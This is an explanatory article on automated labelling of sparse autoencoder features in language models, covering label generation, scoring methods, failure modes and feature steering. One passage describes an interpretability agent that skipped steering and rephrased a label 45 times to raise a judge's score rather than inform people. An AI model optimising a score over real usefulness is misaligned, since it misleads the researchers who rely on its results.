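# Using automatically generated labels of sparse autoencoder features to audit, steer and debug language models

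## How a feature gets its label

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal computations of a large language model to split them into parts, called features, that a person can recognise. One feature might respond to Arabic script and another to mistakes in computer code. Each feature gets a label, which is a short description in plain words. People use these labels to choose which features to turn up or down, search a model for behaviour nobody has noticed, explain a particular answer, find the source of an error, and build classifiers that a person can read.

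Other language models write nearly all of the labels, because there are too many features for people to label. *DECODE* (2026), a study of how automated labelling goes wrong, reports that a typical SAE has between 16,384 and 262,144 features. The largest of the three SAEs trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) had about 34 million. About 65% of those never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, but labelling the rest at one minute each would still take one person over twenty years without sleep. Anyone who uses features at scale therefore relies on labels that no human has checked one by one.

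### Activations, features and directions

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. A single entry in this vector rarely stands for just one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper explains this by superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions.

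It works in two steps. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a strength for every feature $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. A feature fires on a token when its strength there is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features that fired:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

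$F$ is the number of features, $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a learned constant, and $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, the vector that the feature adds to the rebuilt activation when it fires. Training penalises the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, and also the total strength of the features, which pushes most strengths to zero. In the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, fewer than 300 features fired on a token on average. The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the original activations, so the features may miss as much as 35% of it.

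Since a feature is a direction, an experimenter can push a model along it while it runs. Steering adds a multiple of the decoder direction to the activation, and ablation subtracts whatever the feature was contributing:

$$\text{steering:}\quad x' = x + \alpha\, d_i \qquad\qquad \text{ablation:}\quad x' = x - f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The later layers then run on $x'$ instead of $x$, and the experimenter looks at how the output changes. Templeton and colleagues use a variant called clamping, which fixes the feature's strength at a chosen value $c$, so that $x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i$. Ablation is the case $c = 0$. They do not change the part of $x$ that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so only the chosen feature changes.

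### Writing the label

Automated interpretation is a pipeline that generates a label for a feature and scores that label. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) published their pipeline as open-source code, along with the prompts.

They first run the model and its SAE over ten million tokens of general text and record where each feature fires. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Google's model Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features did not fire on that text, so there was nothing to base a label on. The choice of text also matters. Templeton and colleagues took their example passages from two public text collections that contained none of the human–assistant dialogue Anthropic had used to fine-tune Claude, and they warn that features related to such dialogue may not show up clearly.

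For each feature the pipeline then selects 40 passages of 32 tokens. It puts the tokens on which the feature fires in double angle brackets and lists their strengths after the passage. In one of the worked examples in the prompt, the passage is "and he was over the moon to find", with brackets round "over the moon" and the highest strength on "moon". A second language model, in this case Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, receives the passages with instructions to describe what they have in common, to keep it short, and not to list alternative readings. The last line of its answer becomes the label. (The instructions tell the model to pass over uninformative passages, but they do not invite it to answer that there is no pattern.)

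Paulo and colleagues follow one real feature through these steps. It fires in passages containing "will contractively return", "a return of responsibility", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The model read these and wrote a label that starts "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change, often indicating a return" and goes on to mention reversals and shifts of position, state or context. The label is a fair summary but slightly loose, because the "return" in "a return of responsibility" is a noun and many verbs of movement have nothing to do with going back.

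Different passages can produce different labels for the same feature. When Paulo and colleagues showed the model only the passages on which one feature fired most strongly, the label described buffers, things that separate or shield. When they used passages from the whole range of strengths, the label was better because it also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. For another feature, the wider sample produced a worse label, a vague remark about tokens near prepositions and articles, while the strongest passages yielded descriptions of food, often leftovers. The passages are also only 32 tokens long, which is too short to show the pattern of a feature that tracks something over several paragraphs.

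Most researchers outside the large companies keep finished labels on Neuronpedia, an open-source website. Its *Introduction* describes it as a public database of model internals with tools for testing them. Visitors can search more than 50 million features and other vectors by the meaning of their labels, or run a text through a model and see which features fire. For example, the page for one feature of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B shows the label "content that provides detailed analysis or explanations" and notes that GPT-4o mini wrote it. The page also lists the tokens whose probability the feature's direction raises most, with "description", "analysis" and "detail" near the top. The feature fires on 0.012% of tokens.

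The list of promoted tokens and the label usually come from different sources. The list is computed by multiplying the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that converts the model's last activation into scores for each possible next token, so it gives a rough idea of how the feature affects the output. Only some labelling methods show this list to the model that writes the label. For example, Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* supplies the ten most promoted tokens along with 24 tokens of text around each point where the feature fires most strongly. Two labels on the same site can therefore be based on different evidence, and only the method name next to each label indicates this.

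### How the method grew

Automatic labelling predates the common use of SAEs. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much older model. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had a label that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting.

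A neuron that responds to four unrelated things is hard for a person or a model to describe in a phrase, which was one reason to look for better units. Later in 2023 Bricken and colleagues split the 512 neurons of a one-layer model into 4,096 features, which were far easier to interpret. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues found that features were also easier to interpret than neurons in a model in public use, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained SAEs with one, four and 34 million features, and one of these features led Claude to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They had Claude 3 Opus label 100 random features and 100 random neurons, and the features were clearly more interpretable. They also found the labels useful as something like variable names, which let them see at a glance what they were looking at.

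Cost was the remaining obstacle for anyone without a large budget. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that its pipeline could label and score 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300 with Llama 3.1, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. Most of the saving came from scoring. Writing a label took about 960 prompt tokens and 30 output tokens, while the older way of scoring one took over 24,000 prompt tokens for five passages. A year later Paulo and colleagues estimated that writing labels without scoring them would cost $200 per million features.

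### Labels without passages

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer approach that does not use the passages. It trains a language model to describe a decoder direction that has been added to the model's own activations. The prompt is always the same and ends with "The target concept is:", which the model completes. At a chosen layer, the method applies the steering equation to the last four tokens of the prompt, scaling the direction to the size of the activations there. It trains only the part of the model after that layer, using pairs of directions and existing labels from Neuronpedia.

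Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features by hand from an SAE for Google's Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the passages that activated the feature most strongly had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, the Neuronpedia label was accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22. So before using the labels, they had another language model filter the features, keeping only those with consistent passages and a specific label that fitted them.

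Without training, Gemma 3 27B's description of the added direction matched the Neuronpedia label for under 3% of features. After training on 48,000 pairs, it matched for 52.3% of a broad set of new features and 56.1% of a set with stricter quality requirements. It matched for 80.5% of a third set, which met the stricter requirements but came from the start of the dictionary, where this kind of SAE puts the features that matter most for rebuilding activations. With only 1,500 training pairs, the match rate on the broad set was 36.4%. The trained model also worked, without further training, on a second SAE for the same layer.

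Once trained, the model can label a new SAE quickly, without a run over millions of tokens. But the percentages need careful interpretation. The judge counted two labels as matching even if one was a broader version of the other or they were only closely associated. Every test feature had also passed the filter, and the hand check suggests that many features would not. Meng and colleagues point out that agreeing with Neuronpedia does not make a label right. For one feature, Neuronpedia has "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but the trained model's label, "forever", is better because the feature fires most strongly on that word in passage after passage. In general, though, the model has learned to reproduce descriptions of the text that makes features fire, and reading the decoder direction probably does not make its answers descriptions of what the features do.

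Three other tools read activations and can do some of the same jobs as labelled features. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations with labelled examples, and it is a common baseline for SAEs. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models in which one turns an activation into free text and the other rebuilds the activation from that text.

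### What a label claims

*Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), an introduction from Google for general readers, explains that a feature's label, such as "cats", comes from the passages on which the feature fires. It then explains that you can make a model lean towards a concept by increasing the activation of the feature with that label. This assumes that a description of when a feature fires also predicts what the feature will do.

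The usual pipeline produces an input-side label, which describes the text that makes a feature fire. The label is based on a set of passages, which cannot show how the model uses the feature. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and the label "full stops" would be equally correct in both cases.

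An output-side label describes what a feature does to the model's output. This can differ from what makes the feature fire, because $w_i$ determines when it fires, $d_i$ is what it adds, and the SAE's training objective does not depend on what later layers do with that addition. Bricken and colleagues note that a feature could, in principle, capture a regularity in the text and play no part in how the model works. They therefore tested both when their Arabic-script feature fires and how it affects the output. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. Ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic script, so the same label describes both what the feature responds to and what it does to the output.

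One label often fails to describe both what a feature fires on and which tokens it promotes. EleutherAI describe a feature that fires on function words and punctuation marks with no visible pattern, but promotes tokens such as "her", "she" and "herself". Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, give the example of a feature that fires on words to do with cats and pushes the model towards "cute" and "lovely". They built an agent that writes a separate description of each feature's input and output. Among the features it could describe reliably in both ways, the two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7%. This suggests that a mismatch is common, but the figure should not be read as a rate for SAEs in general, because it comes from a restricted set of features and depends on subjective judgements about whether two descriptions mean the same thing. Labels for neurons have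 similar problems. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL separately as claims about firing and about causation. Even the most confident labels had high error rates on firing and little or no causal efficacy.

Gathering evidence on both the input and output sides of a feature also takes many more tokens. Liu and colleagues' agent used about 758,000 tokens per feature to write, test and revise its descriptions, while EleutherAI's pipeline uses roughly a thousand to write one label. This probably explains why the databases consist mostly of input-side labels.

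The claim that a feature caused a given behaviour is different again, because it concerns one occasion. A feature may fire on mentions of California, and may make a model talk about California when someone turns it up, yet have contributed nothing to the answer in question. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They ablated each feature that fired and ranked the features by how much this reduced the likelihood of the correct answer, Sacramento, relative to Albany. Only three of the ten most strongly active features were also among the ten with the largest effect. They admit that the example is somewhat cherry-picked, and it is a single prompt. But someone reading the labels in order of activation strength would have gone through 69 others before reaching the feature for the Los Angeles Lakers, which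 had one of the five largest effects.

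## What label scores measure and how labels fail

Most published label scores measure how well a label describes when a feature fires, and few measure how well it describes the feature's effect on the model. To produce a score, a second language model, the judge, reads the label and tries to predict the feature's activation on passages that the labelling model did not see. Methods differ in what the judge must predict, so high scores from different methods can mean different things.

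### Four ways to score a label

OpenAI used simulation, the oldest method, to score its labels for GPT-2's neurons. The judge reads the label and a passage and predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Simulation is expensive because it needs a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues estimate that it costs between $3,600 and $18,700 per 100,000 features with Llama 70B as the judge, compared with $588 for detection.

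In detection, the judge reads whole passages and decides whether each one matches the label. For the label about movement and return quoted earlier, the answer should be yes for "were forced to retreat" and no for "frozen pizzas, snacks". Paulo and colleagues use 100 passages on which the feature fires, ten from each tenth of its range of strengths, and 100 on which it does not. The detection score is the share of correct answers, so guessing scores 50%. A high score means the label helps a reader tell the two groups apart.

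Fuzzing tests a label on individual tokens. The judge sees passages with some tokens in brackets and decides whether the brackets mark the tokens on which the feature fires. Suppose a feature fires on "the" only in legal contracts. The label "the word 'the'" would do well on fuzzing but badly on detection, because nearly every passage contains that word. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both.

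Intervention scoring looks at the model's output instead. The model continues a set of prompts with and without steering on the feature, and the judge measures how much more probable the label $z$ becomes after it reads the steered text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{steered text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{unsteered text})\right]$$

Very strong steering can make any feature look easy to describe, because the model repeats a few words. To avoid this, Paulo and colleagues compare features at equal steering strength, measured by how much steering shifts the model's next-token probabilities.

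Scores for firing and scores for effects can disagree. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, features with lower fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. One feature in that layer makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the passages it fires on have no simple pattern, and its detection score is only 0.6. Discarding every label with a low detection score would remove this feature, although its effect is easy to describe.

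The firing scores agree moderately well with human judgement. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 labels fitted passages, and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. But a high average score is weak evidence that an SAE has learned anything. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with random directions or firing patterns averaged 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Small differences between SAEs also call for caution. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs. Two of its metrics failed outright, and the others were noisier and worse at separating good SAEs from bad ones than researchers had assumed.

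### Rare features and balanced tests

Half the passages in a detection test activate the feature. In ordinary text, hardly any do, and this changes what the score means.

Suppose the judge uses a label to predict whether a feature fires on each of 200 passages. It says yes to 90 of the 100 on which the feature fires and no to 90 of the 100 on which it doesn't, so the detection score is 90%. Now suppose the feature fires on one in 1,000 ordinary passages, and the judge applies the label to 100,000 of them with the same error rates. It picks out 90 of the 100 passages on which the feature fires, but also 10% of the other 99,900, which is 9,990. The feature fires on only 90 of the 10,080 passages picked out, or about 0.9%.

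In general, with a hit rate $h$, a correct-rejection rate $r$ and a feature that fires on a share $p$ of passages, the share of picked passages that activate the feature is

$$\frac{hp}{hp + (1-r)(1-p)}$$

For half of the picked passages to activate the feature in the example, the judge would have to correctly reject 99.91% of the non-activating passages. A test with 100 such passages cannot establish that, because even if the judge made no mistakes on them, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. At that rate, only about 3% of the picked passages would activate the feature. Many features also activate on fewer than one in 1,000 passages. Paulo and colleagues put activating passages at less than 0.01% of the relevant text for each feature.

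The false alarms matter a great deal to someone who assumes that the feature will fire whenever a text fits the label, but less to someone who wants to know why it fired on a particular text.

A label's score also depends on which non-activating passages are used to test it. Suppose a feature fires only on landmarks in San Francisco, but its label is "American cities". A random sample of non-activating passages will contain few about other American cities, so the label will pass the test. Passages about Chicago would show that the label is too broad. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) selects non-activating sentences that closely resemble the activating ones. It argues that automatic labels tend to be too broad and reports that these harder tests reveal biases in existing labelling methods.

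### Nineteen failures in fifty labels

Reading individual labels shows how they fail, which average scores do not. In a project for the autumn 2025 cohort of the SPAR research programme, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked the labels of the first 50 features in an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Claude Haiku 4.5 had generated the labels using Delphi, the open-source library that contains Paulo and colleagues' pipeline. They checked whether each label covered most of the feature's activations, was short, withstood attempts to disprove it, had clear boundaries and mentioned any clear effect the feature had on the output. Nineteen labels, or 38%, failed at least one of these criteria.

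Seven of the 19 labels were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described patterns in the input when the feature seemed to be mainly about the next token. For example, one feature predicts a word related to applications, but its label described the text in which this happens. Two labels were wrong. One was "short substrings" for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u", and the other described the preposition "on" when the feature responds to television-related nouns. The last three were accurate but hard to use. One of them used 89 words to list days of the week and time ranges, where "temporal information in formal event announcements" would have been enough.

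The 38% figure is rough. With 50 features, the true rate in this SAE could be from about a quarter to a half, and the figure depends on standards that Parkhamchuk and Payne set themselves. Excluding the three labels that were merely hard to use lowers it to 32%. Still, the seven labels that missed a feature's role in the output suggest a limit of the method, because this pipeline does not show the labelling model which tokens a feature promotes.

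### Why expert labels scored badly

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to fix these problems. It could write test sentences, look at weak as well as strong activations, steer the model and revise its label. They compared its labels for 27 features with Delphi's and with labels by interpretability researchers, who had used Neuronpedia to test prompts and steer the model. The experts did worst:

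| Source of label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 1 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 13 |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 13 |

Parkhamchuk and Payne think the expert labels were better but that the scoring penalised their precision, while broad, simple labels did well. They also suggest that many SAE features have no clean description, which would limit how high any label could score.

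The examples partly support this. Delphi's label for one feature was just the phrase "so far", and it scored 97.5% on detection. The expert label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. The expert label was broader, so breadth cannot explain the gap. Any careful reader using the expert label would say yes to a passage containing "so far". The more likely explanation is that the judge, also Claude Haiku 4.5, had trouble applying a longer label with several conditions. Breadth did not guarantee a good score either. "Month names in temporal contexts" scored 95% on detection for one feature, while "function words in narrative text" scored 39% for another.

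The embedding scores fit this explanation. A small model turns the label and the passages into vectors, and the label scores well if its vector is closer to those of the activating passages than to those of the others. No judge has to apply the label as a rule, and the experts were less than two points behind. This support is weak, because embedding scores correlated at only 0.32 with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study.

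Some of the gap also arises because detection tests how well a label describes a feature's input and gives no credit for describing its output correctly. The expert's label, which described a feature as anticipating a word related to applications, scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. The expert's label probably didn't score lower because a human wrote it, since Paulo and colleagues found that human-written labels scored about as well as those by Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

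The evidence for a ceiling on label scores is weaker. The experts scored 27 points below Delphi on detection, so the three methods cannot all have been close to one. The automated methods had not reached a ceiling either, because a simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the best-scoring label beat both of them. The best scores fell from 91.6% for the five features most concentrated on a single token to 76.7% for the five whose activations were most spread out. That could mean that diffuse features have no clean description, but it could also mean that the judge needs a simple rule, and each group has only five features.

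The agent rarely used its steering tool, because learning about a feature's effects did not improve the detection or fuzzing score. On one feature, it stopped investigating and rephrased its label 45 times for a gain of about 2%. An agent that targets these scores learns which labels the judge can apply, and those labels may not tell a person what they need to know about the feature.

### Texts that fit but do not activate the feature

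Sensitivity is the share of texts fitting a label on which the feature fires. In medical statistics, the word means the hit rate, a different quantity. A label can get a perfect detection score even when sensitivity is low. Suppose a feature labelled "watermelon" fires on only half of all mentions of watermelons. The 100 activating passages will all mention watermelons, and the 100 random ones almost certainly will not, so the label gets a perfect score.

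In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often a feature activates on new texts similar to those that activate it. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 short activating passages, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many activated the feature. They left the feature's written label out of the prompt so that a bad label could not make a good feature look unreliable. In early trials, adding an automatic label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, which they attributed to labels that were too general or imprecise.

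Of 1,347 features in a large SAE for Gemma 2 2B whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or below, making them unreliable by this measure. Twenty-three of them scored 0.2 or below. Parkhamchuk and Payne overstate the result when they cite the study as finding that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity.

Badly written test passages do not seem to explain the failures. Human raters compared 62 generated texts that had not activated the feature with real passages that had, without knowing which were which. They judged 79% of the generated texts and 83% of the real passages indistinguishable from the feature's examples.

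These figures are much higher than the 0.9% in the worked example because the generated texts closely imitate passages that activate the feature, whereas a written label can fit many other texts. The study also covers only 2,061 of the 10,000 features sampled, those that fired often enough and still fired when Tian and colleagues cut the passages to about 20 tokens. Sensitivity may be worse for rare features and for those that depend on long context. Average sensitivity also fell with SAE size, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

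### Labels for what a feature does

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes two ways to generate output-side labels. VocabProj gives the labelling model a list of promoted tokens like Neuronpedia's and the tokens that the feature suppresses most. TokenChange fixes the feature at a high strength on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. Both methods need far less computation than searching a large body of text for activating passages.

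They compared these labels with the usual input-side ones on two tests. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and five that should not, and the label passed if the first group activated the feature more strongly on average. For the output test, a judge read three sets of generated text, one from steering the feature and two from steering random features, and chose the set that best matched the label. Input-side labels usually did better on the input test and output-side labels on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining the two kinds of evidence worked best on both tests.

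In the output test, even with the best labels, the judge picked the right set only about two-thirds of the time for SAEs trained on the model's main stream of activations, and 45–50% of the time for SAEs trained on the output of one part of each layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Guessing would be right one-third of the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the test as fairly noisy, so some of these failures may not be due to the labels.

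Some features make sense only when you know both what activates them and which words they promote. One feature fires on sentences about competition in business and finance and promotes words to do with war, so it probably helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared input-side and VocabProj labels by hand for 100 features, using labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of features. For 23%, the VocabProj label was a broader version of the input-side one, so agreement rises to 64% if broader versions count as matches. For another 23%, the two labels described different aspects that made sense together, and for 13% they had no clear relation.

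Output-side labels can also help with features that never fired on the sample text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used promoted and suppressed tokens to write prompts for features that Neuronpedia had classed as dead. The prompts activated 62% of the dead features from the main activation stream, but only 9.1% of those from MLP outputs. In 73% of successful cases, the prompt was the start-of-text marker followed by a single token. These features can therefore fire, but such artificial prompts reveal little about when they would fire in ordinary writing. VocabProj and TokenChange also work poorly for features that single tokens cannot express, such as one that tracks position in a text.

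Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, go further and use neither sample texts nor a labelling model. They compare the two vectors that define a feature with the model's own vocabulary matrices:

$$\text{input tokens:}\quad w_i W_E^{\top} \qquad\qquad \text{output tokens:}\quad \mathrm{norm}(d_i)\, W_U$$

$W_E$ turns tokens into vectors when they enter the model, and Neuronpedia uses $W_U$ to compute its lists of promoted tokens. If the highest-scoring tokens form a coherent group, such as "freezer", "ice" and "frozen", they serve as the feature's description.

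In Llama 3.1 8B, this method found coherent input tokens mostly in early layers and coherent output tokens mostly in late layers. In the two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of features had coherent output tokens on average. The exact share depends on a cutoff that Liu and Deng set at the midpoint of one layer, but many features had no clear token meaning under any reasonable cutoff.

They tested the predictions by ablation. In 88–100% of pairs, removing a feature with coherent output tokens changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable feature did. Some agreement is expected because they chose features whose directions line up with those tokens, but the test shows that later layers do not cancel the effect.

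Liu and Deng also studied attention, the process by which a model moves information between tokens. Some features mainly affect which other tokens a token attends to, or how much attention it receives. Ablating features that strongly affect which tokens are attended to changed the relevant attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as ablating comparable features. Such a feature can have a large effect on the model even if neither the passages that activate it nor the tokens it promotes suggest a useful label.

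### Testing and revising labels

Several systems treat a label as a hypothesis to test. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built SAGE, an agent that proposes several explanations for a feature and designs experiments to choose between them. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) describe a similar system, InterpAgent, in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. For each candidate label, InterpAgent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then runs them through the model. It ranks the labels by their average position on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and the size of the difference in activation. It then examines where the top label did badly and proposes new ones.

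One feature was first labeled as "knowledge and understanding" in technology and troubleshooting. After testing, the agent found that the feature fires on informal French in that setting, which the first label did not mention. For another feature, labels about computer code and labels about medical research did about equally well, so the agent reported that the feature probably has more than one meaning.

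The overall results are less convincing. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label ranked first for 79.2% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 63.5% with GPT-4o mini. But up to four revised labels competed with one original. If all five were equally good, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The results for Gemini and Claude are therefore close to chance, and with GPT-4o mini the original won more often than chance would predict. Comparing the original label directly with the final one on new passages would be more informative. Steering is also optional in InterpAgent and does not count towards the ranking by default, so a better-ranked label is still mainly a better description of what makes the feature fire.

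Testing can also show that a plausible label is wrong. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that seemed to detect reasoning because they fired more on worked-out solutions than on other text. Such a feature might respond only to words and phrases typical of those solutions. Across 22 configurations, the researchers inserted characteristic tokens into text without reasoning to see whether the features would fire. They also used a language model to search for counterexamples, including altered versions of strongly activating solutions on which a feature no longer fired. The conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, adds a small experiment in which steering barely changed benchmark results. It concludes that, in these settings, SAEs can favour simple patterns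 that accompany reasoning. A label such as "step-by-step reasoning" could therefore score well on ordinary text even if the feature responded only to those patterns.

### Splitting, absorption and larger dictionaries

Some labels fail because the feature does not match the concept that its activating passages suggest. In feature splitting, a broad feature in a small SAE corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Templeton and colleagues found a general San Francisco feature in a smaller SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, and separate features for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and the Presidio in the largest one. A label for the broad feature may therefore match no single feature in another SAE of the same model.

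In absorption, a broad feature remains but stops firing on some of the cases it should cover. A mathematics feature, for example, might stop firing on algebra because a more specific algebra feature fires instead. Training encourages this because it penalises active features. If the algebra feature's direction already includes what algebra shares with the rest of mathematics, activating both features would add a penalty for little benefit. The broad feature would still fire only on passages about mathematics, so its automatic label would be "mathematics", with no mention of the algebra exception.

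These problems have led some researchers to doubt that SAEs find a model's basic units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) argues that an SAE cannot provide a unique and complete list of such units.

More recent evidence is more favourable. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, only a few of which are active on any text. They prove that, under certain conditions, larger SAEs should recover more of these features, beginning with the most common. A small SAE would then be incomplete, but many of its features should reappear in every larger one.

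They tested this on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features, trained on two models that convert whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a close match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions in data, gave an overlap of at most 15%.

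Peng and colleagues also explain why a broad feature might disappear and come back as an SAE gets larger. An SAE with room for only one feature about pets will learn a general pet feature that fires on both dogs and cats. With room for two, it does better with one for "pet and dog" and one for "pet and cat", so no single feature fires on pets in general. With room for three, it can learn pet, dog and cat separately.

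They found this pattern for inputs beginning with the letter "a". In the SAE with 512 features, the "a" feature fired on 96% of inputs beginning with "ab" and 88% of those beginning with "ap". With 2,048 features, the rates fell to 24% and 34%. They rose back to 95% and 93% in the largest SAE, which also had separate features for "ab" and "ap". The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features per text as the largest ones, so much of the splitting may come from allowing too few active features.

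This result may not hold for the SAEs that people usually label. Peng and colleagues studied one vector per text, while most labelled features come from a language model's internal activations, one for each token, which they suggest testing next. In Gemma 2 2B, Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew from 65,000 to a million features, although Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that broad features should eventually recover. Consistent with that theory, sensitivity was higher in SAEs of the same size that allowed more active features. Larger SAEs may therefore produce more dependable features, provided that the number of active features grows too. Even a feature that reappears in every SAE needs an accurate label, and matching directions between SAEs does not test the label's accuracy.

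## Choosing features to steer by their labels

The most direct use of a label is to find a feature to steer. Someone who wants a model to bring up a subject or adopt a tone searches the labels for that subject or tone, picks a feature from the results and increases its activation. Most labels describe the text that makes a feature fire, so this works only if a feature that fires on a concept also makes the model produce it. Some features do this strongly, but many others with equally good labels have little effect or push the model towards something else.

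### From a search to a steered answer

Louapre (2025) followed the whole procedure for one concept in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*. He wanted Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to talk about the Eiffel Tower, so he searched Neuronpedia for matching features and found some in every layer with a published SAE. Features in early layers tend to respond to particular words, and features in late layers to the words the model is about to write. He therefore chose layer 15 of 32, where only one feature clearly matched. The passages that activated it most strongly were mostly travel writing about Paris, which supported the match.

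The steering strength was harder to choose. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" as if it were a large metal structure, and at 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. But when Louapre asked for business ideas, a strength of 8 had no obvious effect, and at 11 the model clearly mentioned the tower. Because a strength that suits one prompt can fail on another, he used 400 instructions for tuning and another 400 for the final test. A second language model graded each answer on whether it mentioned the tower, followed the instruction and read fluently.

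The best steering strength was about half the size of a typical activation at that layer, and only strengths close to it worked. Steering several Eiffel Tower features together worked only slightly better than steering one. A system prompt telling the model to mention the tower in every answer worked better than any of the steering methods.

### Golden Gate Claude and Goodfire's product

Louapre was trying to reproduce Golden Gate Claude, the demonstration that made feature steering famous. For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. Claude kept bringing up the bridge or spoke as if it were the bridge, with no change to the prompt. Templeton and colleagues had reported subtler effects. When they clamped a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum, Claude's advice on getting to a grocery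 store down the street changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, point out that Anthropic uses steering both to control the model and to check that a feature's label is right. Passing this check is good evidence for that feature's label but little evidence for the labels of other features, and Anthropic had millions to choose from. Ronge and colleagues repeated the main experiments with public SAEs for Llama 3.1. They could steer the model, but success depended on the layer, the steering strength and the context. They also found it hard to tell features on similar themes apart, which is a problem for anyone choosing a feature from a list of search results.

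Anthropic's steering strengths were also too high for the smaller model. Anthropic used five to ten times a feature's maximum activation, which would be about 25 to 50 for Louapre's feature, but strengths above 20 almost always produced gibberish.

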